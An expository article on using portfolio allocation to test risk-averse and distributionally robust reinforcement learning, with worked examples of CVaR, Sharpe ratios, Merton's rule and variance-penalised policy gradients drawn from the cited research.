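# Portfolio allocation as a test of risk-averse reinforcement learning under distributional uncertainty

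## The portfolio problem and the terms it uses

Portfolio allocation is the task of dividing wealth among assets such as shares, bonds and cash, and revising the division over time. Machine learning researchers use it to test methods meant to avoid large losses and to cope with a market that behaves differently from the one the methods learned on. These are reinforcement learning methods, in which a program (the agent) acts, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to improve a long-run total of rewards or costs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) describes the usual formal setting, the Markov decision process. This process has states (the possible situations), actions, a probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward or cost for every move. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and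 action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. In most recent work the policy is a neural network, and the agent learns by adjusting the network's parameters.

### The portfolio as a decision process

*Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) uses a small version of the task, in which an agent divides its wealth among three risky assets and may change the division in each of 12 periods over a year.

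The state is what the agent knows before it chooses, which here is the time and the three prices. The paper lists price history, estimates of volatility and the agent's current wealth as possible additions. Wealth can be left out here because doubling it doubles every gain and loss, and the measure of risk with them, so the best proportions do not change. An investor with a fixed target, such as a debt due at the end of the year, would need wealth in the state, because how much risk is worth taking depends on whether the investor is ahead of the target or behind it.

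The action is a list of weights giving the share of wealth invested in each asset. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, which rules out short selling (borrowing an asset to sell it) and investing borrowed money. A neural network can output any numbers, so Coache and colleagues pass its output through the softmax function, which turns each number $x_i$ into $e^{x_i}/\sum_j e^{x_j}$. For example, outputs of 1, 0 and −1 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax weights can come close to zero but never reach it, so such a policy always holds some of every asset.

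Write $y_t$ for wealth at time $t$, $w_i$ for the weight of asset $i$ and $r_i$ for its return over the coming period. Wealth then moves by the rule

$$y_{t+1} = y_t\,\Big(1 + \sum_i w_i r_i\Big).$$

Suppose the agent has 100 units of wealth and chooses weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. Over the period, the first asset gains 4%, the second loses 2% and the third loses 10%. The portfolio return is 0.5 × 4% − 0.3 × 2% − 0.2 × 10% = −0.6%, and wealth falls to 99.4. The price changes also shift the holdings to about 52%, 30% and 18%. To restore its original weights, the agent has to sell some of the first asset and buy more of the other two, and the formula doesn't include the cost of those trades.

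The cost of a period is the loss in wealth, $c_t = y_t - y_{t+1}$, which is 0.6 in the example. A gain counts as a negative cost. If the agent restores its weights and the three assets then return 3%, 0% and 5%, the portfolio gains 2.5%, wealth rises to 101.885 and the second cost is −2.485. The two costs add up to −1.885, the starting wealth minus the final wealth. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning in Portfolio Management* (2018) points out that reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards, whereas wealth compounds, so final wealth is a product over periods. Defining costs as changes in wealth avoids this mismatch because, unlike percentage returns, they add up to the overall result.

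Portfolio models also commonly assume that the agent's trades affect its own wealth but not prices. In the model in *An Approximate Solution Method for Large Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2012), for example, returns follow a random process that is independent of the investor's position. This assumption is reasonable for a small investor in large, busy markets. It also makes training efficient, because a researcher can replay the same price path under any number of policies.

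### What makes an objective risk-averse

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return (total reward). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the standard example of how such an agent treats risk: it is indifferent between a sure 100 and a coin flip that pays 0 or 200. A risk-averse objective ranks the sure 100 higher because it scores a policy on more than its average result. Several such scores are in use.

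Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the oldest of these risk measures. The Sharpe ratio divides the expected profit by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Finance textbooks usually subtract the return on a riskless asset from the profit first. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) lists four ways to build an objective from these quantities: maximise the expected reward under a cap on variance, minimise variance under a floor on the expected reward, maximise the Sharpe ratio, or maximise the expected reward minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

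Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, for a chosen share of all outcomes. For example, portfolio A has ten equally likely results for the year, in per cent: −12, −6, −3, 0, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 14. The worst 20% are −12 and −6, so the CVaR at that share is a loss of 9%. When the share does not cover a whole number of outcomes, part of one outcome is counted. The worst 25% consist of −12, −6 and half of −3, which gives (12 + 6 + 1.5) / 2.5, a loss of 7.8%.

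Two altered versions of portfolio A show how the scores differ. Portfolio B changes only the best result, from 14 to 34, and portfolio C changes only the worst, from −12 to −22.

| Portfolio | Mean | Variance | Sharpe ratio | CVaR of the worst 20% (as a loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 52 | 0.28 | 9 |
| B (best result raised) | 4 | 136 | 0.34 | 9 |
| C (worst result lowered) | 1 | 89 | 0.11 | 14 |

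B is the riskiest of the three by variance alone, although none of its results is worse than the matching result of A or C. Variance counts an unexpected gain as heavily as an unexpected loss. The Sharpe ratio ranks B first, as most investors would. CVaR is the same for A and B, because a better best case doesn't change the worst 20% of results. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) makes the same distinction between measures of the tail and measures of overall spread, and favors variance for manufacturing, where any deviation from the norm is a fault. Portfolios are different, and CVaR has become a common choice for them.

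When the share is 100%, the average is the plain mean, and as the share shrinks towards zero, the average approaches the worst case.

Papers label the CVaR level in opposite ways. Coache and colleagues write CVaR with the subscript 0.9 for the average of the worst 10% of costs. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) defines the subscript as the share averaged, so the same 0.9 means the worst 90%. For portfolio A, the first reading gives a loss of 12 and the second a gain of about 0.7. Rawat uses both conventions within a few paragraphs, defining the level as the fraction of worst outcomes and then labelling the worst 5% as "CVaR 95". To avoid confusion, the rest of this text names the share in words, as in "CVaR of the worst 10%". Other names for CVaR include expected shortfall, average value-at-risk and superquantile.

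The risk measure can be static, applied once to the total result at the end of the horizon, or dynamic, applied at every step to the next cost plus the risk of what follows.

### Randomness inside a model, and doubt about the model

Every number in the table is calculated as if each result had a probability of exactly 10%, but nobody knows such probabilities for a real market. Tamar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Inherent uncertainty is the randomness of the system itself, and parametric uncertainty is imperfect knowledge of the system's parameters. They note that an investor faces both, knowing neither the parameters nor the path that the market will take. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) calls uncertainty about parameters epistemic. Papers on robust methods often use the term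 distributional uncertainty for not knowing the probability distribution of returns.

Variance, the Sharpe ratio and CVaR, as computed above, account only for inherent uncertainty. Suppose that in portfolio A the result −12 actually has a probability of 20% and the result 14 never occurs. The CVaR of the worst 20% is then a loss of 12 instead of 9, and the mean is −0.6 instead of 2. A risk-averse investor who used the original probabilities would have underestimated the tail loss and overestimated the mean.

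*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) illustrates the problem with a driving task. A car has to reach a target cell, and the training data include only a few visits to the hazardous cells on the way. If none of those visits ended in a crash, the simplest estimate of the crash probability is zero. Under that estimate, neither the worst 10% of outcomes nor the worst 1% includes a crash. Choosing a smaller, more cautious share does not help, because the model leaves out the danger. A market model fitted to a few calm years has the same defect.

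Robust methods use a reference model, an uncertainty set and a tolerance. The reference model, which many papers call the nominal model, is the market model on which the agent trains, either simulated or estimated from data. Jaimungal, Pesenti and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robust Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* that it should not be trusted too far because models are approximations, whether they come straight from data, from fitting a parametric family, or from an assumption about how prices move. The uncertainty set contains the distributions near the reference model that the researcher considers plausible. The tolerance, usually written ε, is the radius of that set. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the radius, and *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it the robustness budget.

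Defining "near" requires a measure of distance between distributions. A popular one is the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the least average amount by which outcomes must move to turn one distribution into another. Turning portfolio A into the darker version above means moving a tenth of the probability from 14 to −12, a distance of 26, so the average movement is 2.6. The darker version is therefore within a tolerance of 3 but not a tolerance of 2. At a tolerance of zero, only the reference model remains and the robust risk measure reduces to the original one, as Coache and Jaimungal (2025) note in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures*.

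A robust policy is the one that does best when the worst member of the uncertainty set is true. For some sets, it is the same as the ordinary policy. Benyamine and colleagues treat this worst-case criterion as one of several options, along with averaging over the plausible models and taking a percentile or a CVaR across them. Tamar and colleagues leave parametric uncertainty to learning, on the view that more experience reduces it.

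Risk aversion and robustness can therefore occur separately. An agent may minimise the CVaR of the worst 10% under a single model that it treats as correct. Another may ignore the spread of returns and still guard against model error, as in the robust objective of *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, which maximises the expected return under the worst plausible model. Mathematically, though, the two overlap. The CVaR of the worst 20% equals the worst expected loss over all reweightings that raise no outcome's probability more than fivefold. In portfolio A, the worst reweighting puts half the probability on −12 and half on −6, which again gives 9. CVaR is thus already a kind of worst case over models, but these models only reweight outcomes in the reference model, so they cannot include a crash that it lacks.

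### Distributional reinforcement learning

Distributional uncertainty is different from distributional reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) motivates these methods with two actions that have the same expected return and very different risks. For portfolio A, a standard method would learn only the mean, 2, while a distributional one would learn all ten results or something close to them. In Rawat's description, the network outputs a set of quantiles, the values below which given shares of the returns fall, and averaging the lowest quantiles gives a CVaR.

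This is a convenient way to make an agent risk-averse, but it does not by itself address distributional uncertainty, because the network learns the distribution produced by the training market. If that market is wrong, the network learns the wrong distribution. The two fields are also easy to confuse because both use the Wasserstein distance. Distributional reinforcement learning uses it in proofs that the estimated distribution converges to the true one for the training model, while robust methods use it to set the size of the uncertainty set. A method can be both distributional and robust, and a few are.

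### The four choices in an experiment

Any portfolio experiment on robust, risk-averse learning combines a market, a risk criterion, an uncertainty set and an evaluation. The market covers the number of assets, whether cash is included, and how prices move. Price movements can matter even when average prices are the same. For example, Coache and colleagues simulate two markets with the same expected prices, one in which prices wander freely and another in which they return towards a trend.

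A full description of the risk criterion names the measure, the share of outcomes it covers if the measure is CVaR, and whether it applies to the final result or at every step. A full description of the uncertainty set gives its distance, its tolerance, and the distribution at its center. Some researchers center the set on the probabilities of moving between states, while Coache and Jaimungal center it on the distribution of the cost-to-go, which is the cost of the next step plus the assessed risk of all later steps. Using no robust method amounts to setting the tolerance to zero.

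To evaluate a trained policy, the researcher chooses the market to test it in, the number of simulated years, the policies to compare it with, and the metrics to report. The test market may be the reference model again or a shifted market, whose return distribution differs from the reference model's. The reported metric need not be the one minimised in training. When two policies were trained on different criteria, a metric tends to favour the policy trained on it.

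## Why researchers test on portfolio allocation

Portfolio allocation appears in many papers whose main subject is something else. Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, tested a risk-averse learning method on 30 simulated assets before applying it to a robot arm that had to return badminton shuttlecocks. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, used a portfolio environment built from real market data as one of several tests. Coache and colleagues tested on both portfolio allocation and statistical arbitrage (trading on temporary gaps between prices), and Coache and Jaimungal used portfolio allocation as the only experiment for their robust method.

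Other recent work starts from the finance problem. Xie trained an agent to divide one dollar between two risky assets (*Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning in Continuous Time with Application to Dynamic Portfolio Selection*, 2025). Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues studied an investor who does not know the average return on stocks (*Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections*, 2025). Halperin and Itkin studied institutions large enough to move prices (*SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization*, 2026), and Li, Yu and colleagues studied investors who are not allowed to sell short (*Optimal portfolio and consumption under no-shorting constraints*, 2026).

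The reasons for this popularity are mostly practical, and nearly all of them limit what a good result can show.

### Prices that the agent cannot move

Researchers usually assume that trades do not move prices. This makes prices exogenous, which in Coache and Jaimungal's terms means that actions do not affect the distribution of the states. An agent can then train on historical data, not only on a simulator.

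*On-line reinforcement learning for optimization of real-life energy trading strategy* (2023) explains why this works. The state has an uncontrollable part, such as the weather, which evolves regardless of the agent's actions, and a controllable part, which follows a known formula from the agent's action and the uncontrollable part. A researcher with one recording of the uncontrollable part can therefore compute what would have happened under any strategy. In the portfolio task, prices are the uncontrollable part, wealth is the controllable part, and the formula is the wealth rule from the previous section.

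In the earlier example, three assets returned 4%, −2% and −10%, and 100 units of wealth became 99.4. Equal weights would have left 97.3, and holding only the first asset would have left 104. One period of returns is enough to calculate the result of every possible portfolio, including those that nobody held. In an ordinary decision process, the data include only the outcome of the action the agent took.

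Supply chains are an intermediate case. The simulator in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) can replay past demand, sales prices, ordering costs and delivery times under a new ordering policy, but it has to simulate stock on hand and open orders. Only unconstrained demand (what customers would have bought if the product had been in stock) counts as exogenous, because recorded sales depend on what the shop had ordered.

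Replay also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose a stock's yearly return has a standard deviation of 30%, and a researcher compares a policy that holds 44.4% of its wealth in the stock with one that holds 50%, with the rest in cash. If both policies are tested on the same simulated years, their results differ by only 5.6% of the stock's return, so the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.7%. If each policy is tested on separate simulated years, that standard deviation is about 20%, and the researcher needs roughly 145 times as many years for the same precision.

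However, portfolio allocation leaves out much of what makes control hard. A robot that drops a cup has to deal with the broken cup and never learns directly what a firmer grip would have done. An investor's mistake loses money but doesn't change next month's prices, and anyone who sees those prices can calculate what the alternatives would have earned. Success on portfolios is therefore weak evidence that a method can explore, or recover from its own errors, when its actions change its environment. The data are also limited. Ten years of monthly data contain only ten non-overlapping one-year periods. Replaying them adds no new history, and an agent that sees them thousands of times can memorise them.

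The assumption that trades don't affect prices fails for a large fund. In Halperin and Itkin's model, the average return on an asset depends on how much of it the fund holds, and trading costs grow with the square of the trade size. The state has to include holdings, prices and accumulated costs. Recorded prices already reflect the fund's past trades, so replaying them unchanged under another policy would misstate that policy's results. On new data for 14 exchange-traded funds, the learned policy had a markedly higher Sharpe ratio than policies that never adjust or that look only one step ahead. But the researchers had engineered the return signal it traded on, so the experiment tests how well the method uses a good forecast and doesn't show where an investor would get one.

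### Money, cheap simulators and readable weights

Portfolio allocation gives risk an obvious unit, because the outcome is a sum of money, and most people would give up some average profit to avoid a large loss. In the portfolio test of Nass and colleagues, the assets range from a mean return of 4 with a standard deviation of 2 to a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The method maximises the entropic risk measure, $-\frac{1}{k}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-kR}]$, where $R$ is the return and $k$ sets the degree of risk aversion. For normally distributed returns, this equals the mean minus $k/2$ times the variance. The riskiest asset scores $4 - 2k$ and the safest almost exactly 0.5, so the safest scores higher once $k$ exceeds about 1.75. As the formula predicts, larger values of $k$ gave a narrower spread of returns and a lower mean in the experiment.

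Badminton has no such common unit, and few people have a ready opinion on how much average accuracy a robot should give up for a more consistent shot. The trade-off is easy to see in the portfolio task, but researchers still have to choose the value of $k$.

Market simulators also take little compute to run. In *Continuous-time Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Quadratic Variation Penalty*, Jia (2024) simulated 100,000 years of 100 steps each and repeated the run 1,000 times. That makes ten billion price moves for one setting of the algorithm, far more steps than a physical robot could practise.

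These simulators clearly differ from real markets, which is an advantage for research on model error. Coache and Jaimungal fitted theirs to about fifteen months of daily prices for eight stocks. In the simulated market, shares of the cruise company Carnival gain 2.2% on average every half month, which would compound to about 67% over a year. An investor has good reason to doubt such a figure, and a robust method is meant to account for that doubt.

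The average return is the hardest number to estimate. Blanchet and colleagues build their method around this difficulty and treat volatility (the standard deviation of returns over a year) as known. With volatility of 30%, an average over $n$ years has a standard error of 30%/√n, which is 6 percentage points after 25 years and one point after 900 years. More frequent data hardly help, because the estimate of average growth depends only on the first price, the last price and the time between them. Volatility, however, can be estimated from the many small price moves within a single month. An experiment can therefore pose a realistic kind of model error just by changing an average. It cannot show how wrong a real market model would be, because the researcher invents both the training market and the shifted one.

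Finally, a portfolio policy is easy to interpret. A robot's policy outputs motor commands that mean little on their own, whereas portfolio weights show directly which assets the agent favours. Coache and Jaimungal plot the average share of each stock in every period, and their plots show the policy moving towards equal weights as the tolerance grows. Such plots can mislead, because a softmax network whose outputs have barely moved from starting values near zero also produces nearly equal weights. The pattern could therefore come from a cautious agent or from one that has learned very little. Averages over many price paths also hide how the weights respond to prices.

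### Merton's rule, an exact answer to check against

Some versions of the task have an exact solution. The best-known goes back to the economist Robert Merton in 1969. An investor divides wealth between a bond, which pays a riskless rate $r$, and a stock whose price follows geometric Brownian motion, a random path with constant average growth $\mu$ and constant volatility $\sigma$. Trading is continuous and free. The investor values final wealth $X$ by the power utility

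$$U(X) = \frac{X^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 0,\ \gamma \neq 1,$$

where a larger $\gamma$ means more risk aversion. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the best choices approach those of an investor with logarithmic utility, $U(X)=\log X$. The best policy keeps a constant share of wealth in the stock:

$$a^* = \frac{\mu - r}{\gamma\sigma^2}.$$

Jia's example has a stock growing at 10% a year, a riskless rate of 2%, volatility of 30% and $\gamma = 2$. The optimal share of wealth in the stock is 0.08 / (2 × 0.09), or 44.4%. With logarithmic utility it would be 88.9%, and with $\gamma = 4$ it would be 22.2%.

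Jia's formula for the objective shows where the rule comes from. An investor who always keeps a share $a$ in the stock is exactly as well off as with a riskless account that grows at the rate

$$g(a) = r + (\mu - r)\,a - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sigma^2 a^2.$$

The second term is the reward for holding the stock, and the third is the penalty for its risk. The penalty grows with the square of the share, so it eventually exceeds the reward as the share increases.

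| Share in the stock | Equivalent riskless growth per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% |
| 30% | 3.59% |
| 44.4% | 3.78% |
| 50% | 3.75% |
| 88.9% | 2.00% |
| 100% | 1.00% |

An investor with $\gamma = 2$ would rather hold only the bond than only the stock, even though the stock grows five times as fast. The rule doesn't depend on wealth or remaining time, so rich and poor investors hold the same share in the stock, whether they have one year left or thirty. They still have to trade to keep that share constant. If the stock rises 10% while the bond stays flat, the share drifts from 44.4% to 46.8%.

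The table also shows that the objective is flat near its peak. In this example, a share that is wrong by ten percentage points lowers it by only 0.09% a year. A learned policy can therefore have clearly wrong weights and still earn almost the same, so a test that measures only results may need a very large sample to detect the error. Checking the weights against the formula reveals it immediately.

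Xie's experiment shows why such a check is useful. It scored policies by the mean of final wealth minus half its variance, and a formula gives the optimal policy for this criterion. An even split between the two assets returned 22% on average, with a standard deviation of 10%. The learned policy returned 82% with a standard deviation of 87%, and the optimal policy 71% with 72%. The learned policy had a higher average return than the optimal one but took too much risk, so it scored slightly lower, at 1.437 against 1.453. The even split scored 1.217. Xie describes the learned policy's extra volatility over the even split as slight, although its standard deviation is about nine times as large.

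A known answer can also make the test too easy. Jia took the mathematical form of the policy from the exact solution, so the algorithm had to learn only three numbers, including the share $a^*$. The squared error of the learned policy fell roughly in proportion to the number of simulated years, as the theory predicts. This confirms the learning rule. A neural network that also has to learn the form of the policy faces a harder problem, which Jia notes the experiments do not cover.

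Exploration complicates the check further. Many algorithms choose weights at random around their current best guess, and a parameter called the temperature, $\lambda$, sets how widely the weights vary. In Jia's model, drawing the weights at random lowers the equivalent growth rate by $\lambda/2$ a year once learning is complete. Even at 0.3, the lowest fixed temperature in the experiments, that is 15 percentage points, so it makes sense to explore in training and then use only the centre of the distribution. Li and colleagues prove that, in their setting with logarithmic utility, the most likely action of the best randomised policy is exactly the classical portfolio without short selling, at any temperature. The same holds for power utility whenever the randomised problem has a proper solution.

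Merton's rule also shows that risk aversion and doubt about the market can produce identical portfolios, so the motive cannot be inferred from the weights alone. An investor with $\gamma = 2$ who believes the stock grows at 10% holds 0.08 / (2 × 0.09) = 44.4% in stock. An investor with logarithmic utility ($\gamma = 1$) who believes it grows at 6% holds the same share, 0.04 / (1 × 0.09). Jia points out that an objective of this form can express either a dislike of risk or a guard against a wrong model, with the plausible models judged by their Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution departs from another). Here the worst case for the logarithmic investor is a fall in the stock's growth from 10% to 6%.

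### When many periods are one period repeated

Merton's investor solves the same small problem at every moment, and this happens more widely than the phrase "multi-period portfolio allocation" suggests. Let $R_t$ be the portfolio's return in period $t$. Final wealth is the starting wealth multiplied by every $1 + R_t$, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log y_T = \log y_0 + \sum_t \log(1 + R_t).$$

If there are no trading costs and the investor's trades don't move prices, today's weights affect only today's log growth. An investor with logarithmic utility therefore does best by maximising the expected log growth of each period separately. This remains true when returns are predictable, although the weights then change with the forecast.

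With power utility, the investor maximises the expected value of $\prod_t (1+R_t)^{1-\gamma}$, divided by $1-\gamma$. If returns are independent over time, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. Each factor is positive and depends only on that period's weights, so the investor can again optimise each period separately.

Suppose that a stock gains 30% or loses 20% in each period with equal probability, and that cash earns nothing. The logarithmic investor chooses the share of wealth in the stock, $a$, to maximise $\frac{1}{2}\log(1+0.3a) + \frac{1}{2}\log(1-0.2a)$, which gives 83%. An investor with $\gamma = 2$ holds 41%. Neither share depends on whether the investor has one period or a hundred.

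A reinforcement learning agent trained on twelve independent periods of such a market has only one set of weights to find. The weights may be hard to find when there are many assets or the criterion is difficult to optimise, but the agent doesn't need to plan ahead. Some risk measures applied at every step similarly reduce the problem to single-period choices. In these cases, the informative baseline is the myopic policy, which looks only one period ahead. If the learned policy only matches that baseline, the experiment has tested the agent's ability to optimise, not its ability to plan.

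### What makes the order of decisions matter

The reduction fails for power utility when returns are predictable. For example, the same stock might have a 40% chance of gaining 30% in the second period if it gained in the first, and a 60% chance if it lost. After a gain, its expected return is zero, so a risk-averse investor would hold none of it. After a loss, an investor with $\gamma = 2$ would put 83% of their wealth in it. This investor now starts with 45% in the stock instead of 41%, because a first-period loss is followed by better prospects. With the probabilities reversed, better prospects follow a gain, and the starting share falls to 37%. The logarithmic investor starts with 83% in every case.

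Learning about the market creates the reversed pattern. If the investor does not know the stock's average return, a rise is also evidence that the average is high, so good results come with better prospects. Blanchet and colleagues model this with a prior, a probability distribution over possible average returns that the investor updates as prices arrive. They also report that in practice myopic robust portfolios often beat dynamic strategies, which rely heavily on their model and compound its errors when it is wrong. On simulated and real data, their method did better than a myopic robust portfolio when the investor could rebalance often, so planning ahead can help if model error is treated carefully.

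Trading costs matter even when returns are independent, because they make the current holdings part of the state. In Merton's example, moving the share from 46.8% back to 44.4% improves the equivalent growth rate by about 0.005% a year. At the 0.25% trading cost in Moghimi and Ku's portfolio environment, the trade costs about 0.006% of wealth. This is more than it gains in a year, and the next price move may reverse the drift without a trade. The best policy therefore allows some drift, and the amount depends on what the investor expects to happen later. Illiquid assets, which the investor cannot sell on demand, have a stronger effect of the same kind, because buying them today limits later choices.

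The criterion itself can also link the periods. Under Xie's mean-variance criterion, the best share to put into the stock depends on the investor's wealth, which is not the case under power or logarithmic utility of final wealth. For the stock that gains 30% or loses 20%, with a single period left, an investor with one unit of wealth would put 80% into the stock, while an investor with two units would put in 40%, the same 0.8 units of money. Earlier gains and losses therefore change the best action now, even if returns are independent and trading is free. Xie adds the reward accumulated so far and the current discount factor to the state, so that the policy again depends only on the present state.

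## The liquid and illiquid asset problem

Tamar and colleagues introduced a small test problem based on illiquidity in 2012. An investor earns a low fixed rate on cash and can move some of it into an asset that pays much more, but locks the money up for several steps and sometimes pays nothing back. Several later papers reused the problem but kept changing its few components.

### The model

The liquid asset pays a fixed rate, and the agent can sell it at any step. The illiquid asset matures after $N$ steps. Its rate switches at random between a high and a low value, and it defaults with a fixed probability. At each step the agent chooses whether to put a fixed fraction of its cash into the illiquid asset. If it has too little cash, it must wait until an earlier investment matures. Laddering is the practice of investing at regular intervals so that some money keeps coming free.

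The state is a list of $N+2$ numbers: the share of wealth in the liquid asset, the shares that will mature in 1, 2, … $N$ steps, and the current illiquid rate minus its average. All wealth starts in the liquid asset. The reward is the logarithm of the investment return, and these logarithms add up over time. The state does not include the current time step, so the agent cannot behave differently near the end of the horizon.

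The policy gives the probability of buying in state $x$:

$$\mu_\theta(x) = \epsilon + \frac{1-2\epsilon}{1+e^{-\theta \cdot x}}.$$

The parameters $\theta$ contain one weight for each entry of the state. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the probability of buying between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, so the agent always has some chance of buying. This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the tolerance of an uncertainty set.

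*A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2018) uses 50 steps, a maturity of 4 steps, slices of 20%, a switching probability of 10% and a default probability of 5%. One unit of the liquid asset grows to 1.001 in a step, and the illiquid asset has rates of 1.1 and 2. If a slice pays its rate once, at maturity, and the rate is fixed at purchase, one unit in the illiquid asset is worth on average 1.045 at the low rate and 1.9 at the high rate, compared with 1.004 after four steps in the liquid asset. An agent that cares only about the average therefore has reason to buy at both rates.

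### Gradients for the mean and the variance

Let $R$ be the total reward of one episode (one run through all the steps), and let $J$ and $V$ be the mean and variance of $R$. Tamar and colleagues improve the policy by gradient ascent, changing $\theta$ slightly in the direction that raises the objective. They estimate that direction from simulated episodes.

The estimate for the mean is standard. Changing $\theta$ changes the probability of each possible episode. Let $z$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the episode that occurred. The market's own probabilities do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out, so $z$ is just the sum, over the steps, of the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. Then

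$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}[R\,z], \qquad \nabla V = \mathbb{E}[R^2 z] - 2J\,\nabla J.$$

The agent can compute $Rz$ and $R^2z$ after every episode without knowing the default probability. The product $J\,\nabla J$ is harder to estimate because it multiplies two averages. Using the same episode for both gives $R \cdot Rz = R^2z$, and the estimate of $\nabla V$ becomes $R^2z - 2R^2z = -R^2z$. On average this is the gradient of $-\mathbb{E}[R^2]$, so an agent using it to reduce variance would increase the average squared reward. An unbiased estimate needs two independent episodes from the same policy, a requirement known as the double sampling problem.

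Tamar and colleagues avoid it by keeping running estimates $\tilde J$ and $\tilde V$, which they update with larger steps than $\theta$. The policy then changes so slowly that the estimates can keep up with it. To maximise the mean subject to a variance limit $b$, the update after each episode is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\left[R - \lambda\, g'(\tilde V - b)\,(R^2 - 2\tilde J R)\right] z,$$

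where $\beta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty, and $g(x) = \max(0,x)^2$, so the penalty vanishes when the variance is below the limit. The printed version in the 2012 paper has $2\tilde J$ in place of $2\tilde J R$, which conflicts with the paper's own gradient formula and is probably a slip.

The method finds only a local optimum, and the paper includes a small example of why that matters. An agent chooses twice between a reward of 1 and a reward of −1. The four fixed plans give totals of 2, 0, 0 and −2 with zero variance, and any mean between these totals requires random choices, which have variance. Suppose the objective is the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, and the agent starts by always choosing −1. Choosing 1 with a small probability $p$ in one of the two decisions adds $2p$ to the mean and about $4p$ to the variance. If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, every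 small change lowers the score, so the agent keeps taking a certain loss of 2 even though a certain gain of 2 is available.

### Three criteria and the Sharpe ratio

Tamar and colleagues trained the policy on three criteria and plotted the distribution of total reward for each. Maximising the mean alone gave a risky policy with the highest gains. Maximising the mean with a variance limit of 20 gave lower gains and less risk. Maximising the Sharpe ratio gave a policy that almost never bought the illiquid asset. They say this result deserves more research and suggest that other risk measures might be more prudent.

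A possible explanation is that their ratio, $J/\sqrt V$, omits the usual subtraction of the riskless return. The liquid asset has a positive return and no variance, so holding only that asset would make the ratio infinite. With Liu and colleagues' numbers at the low rate, over four steps, putting a share $w$ of wealth in the illiquid asset gives an average profit of about $0.004 + 0.041w$ and a standard deviation of about $0.24w$.

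| Share in the illiquid asset | Ratio without subtracting the riskless return | Ratio after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 0.2% | 8.5 | 0.17 |

As the share in the illiquid asset shrinks, the risk shrinks in proportion, but the interest on cash remains. The ratio therefore rises as the share falls, even at the high rate, where the illiquid asset gains 90% on average in four steps. In the actual problem, the share is fixed and the agent chooses how often to buy, but buying less often has the same effect. Only $\epsilon$ keeps the variance from reaching zero, which is why Tamar and colleagues included it. The policy that maximizes the ratio therefore buys about as rarely as $\epsilon$ allows.

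Subtracting the riskless return would remove this pull towards cash, but it would not determine how much the agent should invest. Over a single period, the corrected ratio is the same whatever share the agent invests.

### A variance penalty that ends all investment

In the liquid and illiquid problem, a cautious agent can hold an asset with a constant return. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, built a market without such an asset. The market has three states: low, medium and high volatility. One asset is risk-free in that the agent knows its rate before investing, but the rate differs between states and is highest when volatility is high. The other asset has the same average return plus random noise. The agent can buy up to five whole units in total, which gives 21 possible actions. Buying more of the risky asset makes the market more likely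 to become volatile, so, unusually, the agent's actions affect prices.

With no penalty on the variance of total reward, the agent bought the risky asset to reach the high-volatility state and its better rate. As Vadori and colleagues raised the penalty, the agent bought less of both assets and left more of its budget idle, and its average reward fell towards zero.

A variance penalty does not distinguish a bad surprise from a change in a known rate. Suppose five risk-free units earn 5 in calm periods and 15 in volatile ones, with equal probability. The mean is 10 and the variance is 25. If the penalty is more than 0.4 per unit of variance, this investment scores lower than earning nothing, even though it never earns less than 5.

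Vadori and colleagues instead penalise only the difference between each reward and its expected value given the current state and action, so the risk-free asset carries no penalty. Under this criterion, a more risk-averse agent moved from the risky asset to the risk-free one and stayed invested.

### Four later versions

Liu and colleagues kept the yes-or-no choice and changed the algorithm. Their starting point is the identity $J^2 = \max_y (2yJ - y^2)$, which replaces the troublesome square with an extra number $y$ that the agent learns. Each update of the policy is then proportional to $(2yR - R^2)\,z$, which needs only one episode. They tuned the risk penalty for each method by grid search and reported these results for total reward:

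| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' main method | 29.754 | 0.325 |
| Same objective, plain gradient ascent | 29.679 | 0.658 |
| Same objective, random choice of which part to update | 29.340 | 0.789 |
| Policy gradient on the mean only | 29.170 | 1.177 |
| Tamar and colleagues' method | 28.575 | 0.857 |

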